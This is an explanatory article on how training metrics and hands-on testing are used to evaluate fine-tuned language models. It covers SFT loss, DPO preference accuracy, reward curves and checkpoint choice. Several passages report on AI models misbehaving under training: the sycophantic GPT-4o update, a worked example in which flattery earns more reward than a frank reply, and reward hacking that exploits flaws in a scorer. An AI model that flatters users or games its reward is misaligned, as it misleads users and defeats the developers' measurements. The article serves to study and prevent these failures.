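# Training metrics and vibe testing in the evaluation of fine-tuned language models before release

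## From the training run to the served model: what is measured at each stage

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and fine-tuning is further training of a trained model to change how it behaves or what it does well. During fine-tuning, developers track numbers computed by the training software. They then test the model on fixed sets of questions and usually also talk to it. These kinds of evidence can disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in the company's ChatGPT service, that did well in most of the company's tests and pleased the small group of users who tried it early, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the update had made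 the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or of their own interest.

Each piece of evidence applies to one version of the model and one set of prompts. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace all of it, but the Allen Institute for AI does. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a whole family of models. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's everyday chat model, went through all the usual stages.

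### The training stages

Fine-tuning starts from a base model. The Olmo developers trained theirs only to predict the next token, on roughly six trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The main metric at this stage is the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule. A base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may continue with another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", instead of answering, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text.

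Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. About 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and others covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles, safety and the use of software tools. Other language models wrote many of the responses. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older examples with answers from GPT-4.1. They also started this stage from a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, which had already been through SFT on long worked reasoning. In a trial on an intermediate version, starting from the sibling model raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points.

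Besides the loss, the usual measure of progress in SFT is token accuracy, the share of tokens in a reference response that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding text. The model does not generate a response during this measurement. High token accuracy therefore means that the model predicts these particular responses well. The people who assembled the data decided beforehand whether those responses were good.

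Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns directly from these pairs, without the model generating new answers during training (*Large Language Models*, 2026). For Olmo 3 Instruct, the pairs covered about 260,000 prompts. In the simplest kind of pair, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one from the same family (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses; the developers assumed that the larger model's was better, which is reasonable overall but surely wrong for some prompts. For other pairs, a GPT model acted as judge. Progress is measured by preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which training has made the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting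 model. Any errors in the labels also affect this measure.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the only stage where training depends on what the model itself writes. The model produces responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 172,000 prompts for this stage. For math prompts, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, a program runs tests, and for instruction-following, it checks whether the response meets every constraint in the prompt. The remaining 50,000 or so prompts are general chat, and another language model scores those responses between 0 and 1.

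The reward curve plots the average score of the model's own responses as RL proceeds. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on the smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, the reward rose in every domain, most steadily for instruction-following and most slowly for code. Other developers use other scorers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for these same stages, used a reward model, a separate model trained to score the quality of a response with a single number, for open-ended requests where no program can check the answer. OpenAI combines reward signals from several sources and notes that their relative weighting shapes the model's final behaviour. A reward curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what did the scoring and on which prompts.

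### Choosing a checkpoint and testing it

A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers usually make several runs with different settings, so they have to choose which checkpoint to release. It can come from any point in a run. The training plots in *Rufus-Air*, for example, mark iteration 29 as the released model. At the end of preference tuning, Ettinger and colleagues carried two candidates forward into RL, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but did better in hands-on testing. They then chose the final checkpoint based on average score, response length and hands-on testing.

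Selection can even produce a model that did not exist at any point in a training run. The SFT version of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Neither run's training curves describe the merged model, so its developers had to test it separately to find out how it behaved.

An offline evaluation is a scored test on a fixed set of prompts, run before users see the model. Developers use these evaluations throughout, to choose between checkpoints and to judge the final candidate. During development of the smaller Olmo models, they took up 10 to 20% of the computing budget. The test sets are often small. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built its SmolLM3 model. The mathematics test for that model has 30 problems, which the model attempts 64 times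 each, and the main test of instruction-following has 541 prompts. Hugging Face also admits that its test of long documents was not ready until a few days before release.

The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after preference tuning and 87.3 after RL. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 16.5 to 20.7 and then fell to 14.1. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares responses with those of another model, it rose from 21.8 to 43.3 and then fell to 40.9. Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much each test varies between repeated runs. PopQA has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so its 6.6-point fall is certainly real. AlpacaEval's is about 1.24, so its 2.4-point fall is less certain. An average over all the benchmarks would show a clear gain from RL and hide the loss on PopQA.

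Hands-on testing happens at the same time. In vibe testing, also called a vibe check, a person informally tests the model on prompts of their own choosing and judges the responses by their own criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey and published comparisons of models to define vibe testing formally, and the freedom to choose both prompts and criteria is the core of its definition. Practice varies between developers. The Olmo team put its own test questions to candidate checkpoints and reused them from one stage to the next, which makes checkpoints easier to compare but makes the tests less likely to reveal unexpected behaviour. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend considerable time with each new model before launch, and the company acknowledges that their assessments involve judgement and taste. Both teams work from sampled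 conversations, which are responses or dialogues drawn from a checkpoint so that someone can read or score them.

People outside the company use a served model rather than a bare checkpoint. A served model combines the weights with the prompt format, system prompt, sampling settings, software and hardware that run them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The sampling settings control how freely the model departs from its most probable next token, and a higher temperature makes its choices more varied. These settings vary even during development. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1.0 in RL and 0.6 for their main benchmarks. Anyone who downloads the model can choose a different temperature.

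A developer that runs its own service can also test the served model on its users. In an A/B test, some users get the new model and others the old, and the developer compares the two on ratings and usage. OpenAI does this with a small number of users after a candidate passes its safety checks. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI then releases the model fully, which took two days for the GPT-4o update, and continues to monitor it.

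The prompts, the scorer and the version of the model being tested all change over the sequence. The prompt counts for the three fine-tuning stages come from Olmo 3 Instruct.

| Stage | Number or judgement | Prompts behind it | Scorer | Checkpoint or served model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Loss; benchmark scores | General text; benchmark questions | Software, against the actual text or an answer key | Checkpoint |
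| SFT | Loss; token accuracy | About 2.15 million training prompts with reference responses | Software, token by token against the reference | Checkpoint |
| Preference tuning | Preference accuracy | About 260,000 training prompts with paired responses | Software, against labels fixed in advance | Checkpoint |
| RL | Reward curve | About 172,000 training prompts, which the model answers itself | Checking programs and a judge model; elsewhere a reward model | Checkpoint, at training settings |
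| Choice of checkpoint | A ranking of candidates | Benchmark prompts and the team's own test questions | Software, judge models and the developers | Checkpoint |
| Offline evaluation | Benchmark scores | Fixed test sets, some with only 30 problems | Answer keys, test programs, judge models | Checkpoint, at evaluation settings |
| Hands-on testing | A tester's impression | Whatever the tester chooses to ask | The tester | Either, depending on how the tester reaches the model |
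| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Whatever a small group of users asks | Those users | Served model |
| Full release | Ratings, usage, complaints | Whatever all users ask | Users and the developer's monitoring | Served model |

### Three separate questions

Much confusion about training metrics comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

Token accuracy, preference accuracy and the reward curve show directly whether the model learned what its developers trained it on. If they stay flat, something is probably wrong with the data, the settings or the code. If they rise, the model has learned to predict the examples, favour the marked responses or earn the reward. Developers need to know that, and getting the numbers takes little effort because the software produces them anyway.

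Training metrics are of little help in judging whether a model has learned the right thing, because they take the examples, the labels and the scorer as given. Hugging Face ran SFT on an early model in the SmolLM family with a well-regarded dataset that turned out to lean too heavily towards science, and the resulting model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. Training had worked, in the sense that the model had picked up the character of its data. Preference pairs carry a similar risk. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so a model trained to favour the larger model's answers may learn to be long-winded as well as to be right. Ettinger and colleagues saw this happen, and for chat prompts they limited the difference in length within a pair to 100 tokens. The GPT-4o update was also mainly a case of a model learning the wrong thing. In OpenAI's early assessment,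 several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations can catch such mistakes if somebody has written a test for them, and hands-on testing sometimes catches mistakes that no test covers.

A well-trained checkpoint can behave differently in service than it did in testing if the system prompt, sampling settings or software differ. OpenAI's first step against the sycophantic update was to change the system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release and before the rollback began. The company reports that this change, which left the weights untouched, was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Such an edit can improve a model's behaviour overnight, but an equally small one can also make it worse after the model has passed every offline evaluation.

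## What loss and training accuracy compute, and how they improve while responses get worse

During supervised fine-tuning, the training software gives the model a prompt and the first part of a reference response, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It does this for every position in the response. Loss and token accuracy are two summaries of the same probabilities. For a reference response of T tokens, the loss is

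loss = −[log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(T)]

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to the reference token at position t, after the prompt and all the earlier reference tokens. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for this stage in the company's TRL training library, has the same formula, and TRL logs the average per token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.001 adds 6.9. Token accuracy ignores these differences and counts only whether the reference token came first, however narrowly.

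Loss can therefore get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose a model ranks the reference token first at 90% of positions, giving it a probability of 0.7 there and 0.1 at the other positions. The average loss is about 0.55. After more training, the model ranks the reference token first at 92% of positions, giving it a probability of 0.95 there but only 0.0005 at the remaining 8%. Accuracy has risen by two points, but the loss has also risen, to about 0.66, because the model has become very confident even where it is wrong.

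Both numbers also depend on which tokens are counted. When the data come as separate prompts and completions, TRL leaves out the prompt by default. For conversations, the developer can switch on an option that counts only the assistant's messages. Without it, both numbers also include predictions of the user's messages and the fixed markers between turns, and the markers are very easy to predict. Token accuracy may therefore not be comparable between runs that count different tokens.

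### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct preceding text at every position during training. This makes training fast and stable, but in ordinary use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes.

At 98% token accuracy, the model's top prediction differs from the reference about four times in a 200-token response. If the misses are independent, the probability that all 200 predictions match is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. At 99% accuracy it is 13%, and at 99.9% it is 82%. Real misses tend to cluster in difficult responses, so the actual share of perfect matches will be somewhat higher. Still, a model with 98% token accuracy will rarely reproduce a long reference response when it generates the whole response itself.

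Token accuracy gives every token the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Most departures from the reference are harmless, such as "large" for "big" or a different order of two examples, and a response can differ from the reference in most of its words and still be just as good. But suppose the 200-token reference response to a request for help with a burglary begins "I can't help with that", and the model's first choice for the opening token is "Sure". This counts as one miss, and teacher forcing then supplies the "I". With the refusal under way, the other 199 tokens are easy to predict, so the model scores 99.5% despite missing the token that decides between refusing and complying. In use, the same model begins with "Sure" and probably goes on to help.

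Arithmetic has a similar problem. If the model gets a figure wrong in the second line of a calculation, teacher forcing supplies the correct figure before the next prediction, so only a token or two is scored as wrong. When the model generates its own text, the wrong figure stays there and every later line builds on it.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes teacher-forced accuracy from generation accuracy, the share of complete answers that are correct when the model writes them unaided. Verma trained a model on CLEVR, a task that involved counting the objects in a picture. Its generation accuracy rose from about 78% at the start of reinforcement learning to 100% after about 127 training steps. Verma concludes that a clean SFT curve proves that a model can continue a correct answer, and that a developer entering a new domain should check separately whether it can produce one.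 This check is easy for counting, which has a single right answer, but for advice or conversation somebody has to judge the responses.

### What preference accuracy counts

DPO, the common method of preference tuning, works with whole responses. For each response in a pair, the software adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, again under teacher forcing, and compares the total with the total under the starting model. The loss for the pair is

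loss = −log σ(β × [change for the preferred response − change for the rejected response])

where each change is the response's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference signal. Before the first update both changes are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

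Hugging Face's TRL manual page, *DPO Trainer*, defines the implicit reward of a response as β times the change. TRL logs preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, as "rewards/accuracies". The training library from the AI company Thinking Machines also logs this accuracy, along with the average margin between the two responses' rewards.

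The loss and the accuracy depend only on the difference between the two changes, not on whether the preferred response has become more likely. The following pair shows how much this can hide when β is 0.1, a common setting.

| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −48 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Rejected | −42 | −70 | −28 | −2.8 |

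The preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as correct, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. Yet the preferred response is now about 3,000 times less likely than before training (e^8 is roughly 2,980). The loss fell because the rejected response became over a trillion times less likely. Hugging Face notes in its manual that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

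The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. The drop by a factor of 3,000 may matter little in itself, because even before training the model would have written that exact preferred response only about four times in a billion billion attempts, and no user would have seen it word for word. The loss is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of that response, but if it moves to responses that mean something else, the model may have got worse at what the pair was supposed to teach, and preference accuracy will still go up.

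### Likelihood displacement

Several teams had noticed by 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. They began with a minimal experiment in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to reply with a single token indicating whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one token marked as preferred and another as rejected, and averaged the results over ten prompts for each pair of tokens.

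The preferred token's probability fell in every reported setting, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer, was among the tokens that gained most.

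This happens because of how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Razin and colleagues show that when each response is a single token, a training update raises a token's log-probability in proportion to how well its vector lines up with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The remaining vector can point in a direction unrelated to the meaning of "No", and other tokens whose vectors lie in that direction gain probability.

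For longer responses, the same analysis leads Razin and colleagues to a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the model's internal vectors over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses as similar. To test the score, they sorted a standard preference dataset by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. An earlier proposed measure, the number of characters that differ between the two responses, did not predict the losses.

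The experiment on refusals is the most worrying for anyone who relies on preference accuracy. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the preferred one. Because the models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO reduced the loss as intended, but on the training prompts the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

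Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred response likely, also prevented the drop, but the refusal rates rose less. The models were small by current standards and the data contained unusually many near-identical pairs, so an ordinary mixture of chat data would probably not cause a collapse on this scale. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models and that displacement is probably often harmless. The risk seems greatest when a developer uses preference tuning to refine something the model already does, since both responses are then likely to be variations on the same behaviour.

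Later papers treat the effect as established and differ mainly on its cause and remedy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and, like Razin and colleagues, associates it with pairs that are too similar or too noisy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead traces it to the implicit reward, which is not constrained to conserve probability, and adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses towards zero and looks for related losses that avoid it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces how strongly training pushes down a rejected response, depending on the current probabilities of both responses.

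One argument against throwing out the troublesome pairs is that the difference between two similar responses may be exactly what a developer wants to teach. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps these pairs and introduces a training method for them, MixDPO. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, MixDPO did better than adding an SFT term and better than an earlier modified loss. That comparison covers one base model and one dataset and comes from the paper that proposed the method, so it is too early to say that filtering is unnecessary. For a developer without time to test all this, the easiest precaution is to plot the log-probability of the preferred responses, which TRL logs as "logps/chosen". When the preferred responses are refusals, as in the burglary example, a steep fall in that line is a good reason to generate some responses and read them.

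### A correct pair in the wrong order

Preference accuracy can overstate progress even when the preferred response gains probability. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves them to −58 and −52. The pair counts as correct because the preferred response has gained probability relative to the rejected one. But the trained model is still about 400 times more likely to generate the rejected response than the preferred one.

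In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability outright. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four well-known models ranked only 40 to 42% of the pairs correctly, or 53 to 54% after a correction for length. The correction matters because preferred responses are usually longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. If training had optimised its objective perfectly on perfect data, the typical uncorrected score would have been at least 93%.

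The loss formula explains much of the gap. If the starting model favours the rejected response by c on the log scale, the loss for that pair must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower before the model ranks the two responses correctly. For the pair above, c is 10 and β is 0.1, so the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313. At −58 and −52 it has reached 0.513, which looks like decent progress on a chart, but the order is still wrong. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. In practice, developers stop training long before that. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, an open model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) reached its lowest point.

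A model that ranks two fixed texts wrongly may still serve users well, because they see only what it writes. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, so they compared it with the win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a baseline, using 500 responses per checkpoint. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from the starting model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would not have caught the decline. The experiment used one small model, one preference dataset and prompts from the training data, but it shows the two measures diverging within a single run.

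Chen and colleagues suggest refreshing the data with pairs the current model wrote, so that it trains on responses it might actually give. But the pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the model itself, and most contained two refusals. Fresh pairs probably help only if the two responses differ in the behavior that training is meant to change.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Responses can also improve while loss rises. The validation loss of OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, began to rise after one epoch of SFT (one pass through the training examples), but further epochs still improved its ratings from human judges. The same happened with LIMA (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its perplexity on held-out text (another way of expressing the loss) rose while its responses improved, and its developers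 chose checkpoints by hand on a small development set. Growing overconfidence, as in the example with 90% and 92% accuracy, probably explains part of this. Another likely reason is that a held-out example contains only one of many good responses, and a model can move away from its wording without getting worse.

The pattern persists in newer systems. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies agents (models that carry out a task over several steps) fine-tuned on demonstrations by a stronger model. In 10 of 11 ordinary SFT runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that performed best on development tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have reduced task success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

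*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for loss. Lower validation loss went with higher judged quality in 14 of 16 combinations of model, tuning method and dataset. The paper concludes that choosing by loss is sound as long as the model, data and tuning method stay the same. This may be compatible with the less favourable results from InstructGPT and the agent experiments. The paper compares runs within one recipe, whereas they compare earlier and later epochs of the same run, and repeated passes over the data make a model overconfident. Neither result should be treated as a general rule.

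The most careful comparison so far is *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026). It covers 75 SFT runs, mostly on mathematics, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and scores 1,038 checkpoints on independent test questions. Within a typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points better than the worst, so choosing well could improve the result. Choosing by validation loss was, on average, 0.76 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

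For 60 of the mathematical runs, Chang and colleagues had each checkpoint generate answers to about 300 validation questions and chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers. This beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but the gain over keeping the last checkpoint was only 0.01 points, give or take about a third of a point. The team repeated the comparison on common-sense questions, with the procedure fixed before training, and got similar results. Choosing by generated answers beat choosing by loss by about one point but had no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint. One reason is that when many checkpoints have similar scores, the highest score is partly due to luck on those questions. For the same reason, a developer should not quote the chosen checkpoint's score on those questions as evidence of its quality.

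These runs were short and used small datasets, and the last checkpoint may be a poor choice in a longer run that goes wrong near the end. For SFT alone, the evidence favours keeping the last checkpoint unless a decent number of generated responses show that another is better. Most developers who publish their methods check generated responses, using benchmarks, judge models or their own reading. Those choosing a final release, such as the Olmo 3 team, combine several of these methods.

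Choosing a checkpoint is even harder when another training stage follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a smaller set of examples for more epochs raised scores on mathematics benchmarks after SFT, but these higher scores did not reliably predict the gains from later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after reinforcement learning. SFT still helped. Even eight examples with corrupted reasoning, which could teach the model little more than the format of an answer, led to a final accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The SFT checkpoint with the best score may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning, and it is safer to carry more than one candidate forward if the budget allows.

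### What the numbers detect

Loss curves are still the quickest way to tell that a run has failed. If the SFT loss stays high and flat from the start, the model is not learning, perhaps because the learning rate is too low. If the loss swings more and more widely, training is becoming unstable. In the practitioner's guide *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) suggests an alarm for whenever the highest of the last ten logged losses is more than twice the earlier average. The usual causes of such a spike are corrupt data, exploding gradients (updates so large that they wreck the weights) and memory faults. A widening gap between training and validation loss is the classic sign of overfitting, but InstructGPT's results suggest that it is a better reason to read some responses than to stop training.

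The DPO loss should start at 0.693, because the model being trained is then identical to the starting model. A first value far from 0.693 suggests that the software loaded the wrong starting model or is processing text differently for the two models. In a sample log from Thinking Machines, the loss is 0.684 about 8% of the way through a run, so a small early change is normal. If preference accuracy then stays near 50%, the model is not learning from the labels, perhaps because the labels are inconsistent.

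These faults all make the text or the labels hard to predict, but data that are wrong in a regular way can produce a good training curve. If a processing error swaps the labels in every pair, preference accuracy rises as usual while the model learns to favour the worse responses. If every example stops mid-sentence at the same length, the model learns to stop there, and its loss falls. Verma describes a similar fault in training models to use tools. The training text includes both what the model wrote and what a search engine or other tool returned, and the software should leave the tool's text out of the loss. If it does not, the model also learns to imitate search results, and the dashboard shows ordinary progress. Verma recommends marking each token as the model's or the tool's while assembling the example, and making the program stop if the number of marks differs from the number of tokens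 or if no token counts toward the loss. Those checks would still miss marks on the wrong tokens, so it also helps to print a few examples with the marks visible and read them before the run starts.

Von Csefalvay also recommends reading the model's responses to a few fixed prompts every 500 steps during the run. He has seen production runs in which the loss kept falling and the gradients looked perfect until the quality of the generated text suddenly collapsed.

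## What a rising reward curve leaves out

The reward curve avoids the main weakness of token accuracy because it tracks the scores of responses that the model itself writes during RL. Whether higher-scoring responses are also better depends on the scorer.

The training software adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective = average reward − β × KL

The reward curve shows the average score of the responses that the model writes to the training prompts. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, the software subtracts each response's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the current one, then averages the differences. Developers penalize this divergence during training because a scorer tends to be least reliable on text unlike anything in its own training data.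 A larger penalty weight, β, keeps the model closer to where it started.

The reward is often a weighted sum of several signals:

reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

OpenAI considers whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company says each of these signals "has its quirks".

The reward curve plots a weighted sum of the reward signals. If a signal rewards the wrong thing or has too much weight, the curve still rises as the model learns to score well on that signal.

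### How flattery can win

Suppose a user shows the model a mediocre business plan, and the model can either reply frankly or flatter the user. The reward is a weighted sum of two scores, one for the quality of the reply and one for how much the user will probably approve of it. The two weights add up to 1.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward, approval weight 0.1 | Reward, approval weight 0.2 | Reward, approval weight 0.3 |
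|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

If approval has weight w in the reward, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.7 + 0.2w, so the flattering reply scores higher when w is above 0.2. At a weight of 0.3, a model that goes from always being frank to always flattering raises its average reward from 0.71 to 0.76. The reward curve rises steadily during this change, even though the quality of the replies falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

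Because there is a tipping point, changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose two teams each add an approval signal with a weight of 0.15. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.755 to 0.73. With both, approval has a weight of 0.3 and the flattering reply scores higher. This pattern fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which a thumbs-up signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

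The KL penalty limits how far the model shifts but does not change the direction of the shift. At the optimum of the objective above, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model flatters 10% of the time and the approval weight is 0.3. The trained model then flatters about 23% of the time if β is 0.05 and about 94% of the time if β is 0.01.

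The small gap in reward also gives little protection. Many current recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the scale of the rewards, so in a group that contains only these two kinds of reply, a lead of 0.05 pushes the model towards flattery as hard as a lead of 0.5 would.

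Real approval ratings seem to favour agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on the habits of chat models, cites work by Sharma and colleagues on five models and several preference datasets. Responses that matched the user's stated view often got higher ratings, and optimising for those ratings could make a model less truthful. The review also covers an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

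### Reward over-optimisation

In the flattery example, the worse reply gets the higher reward from the start. More often, reward and quality improve together for a while, then quality stops improving while the reward keeps rising. Training against an imperfect reward past that point is called reward over-optimisation. In the process, the model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in the reward, which is usually called reward hacking.

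In *Lecture 9* of his course on fine-tuning, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which a test on held-out examples can expose. An over-optimised model also gets higher reward on new prompts, because it has become better at what the scorer measures. Running the same scorer on held-out prompts therefore does not expose over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Collecting human judgements throughout every run would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained a language model against the smaller models. The score from the smaller reward model, called the proxy score, kept rising during training, while the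 gold score peaked and then fell.

For RL, the gold score closely followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of KL, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula still holds beyond the peak, the whole gain is gone once d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and came at a larger d. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same d.

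A stronger KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the model settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main control in practice, which is compatible with this result, since stopping early is useful if the run would otherwise go past the peak in gold score. But someone still has to know roughly where that peak is, and the proxy score does not show it.

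Noise in the reward alone cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy were true quality plus independent random error, with both normally distributed, part of the apparent gain would be luck, but true quality would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had seen. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. A bias that is the same for every response does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward errors among the best responses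 matter most.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work in which quality under an imperfect reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The 2022 experiment treats its gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out errors by human raters, who may prefer responses that only look right.

### The same divergence with model judges

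Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A rubric looks safer than a single opaque score because anyone can read the criteria.

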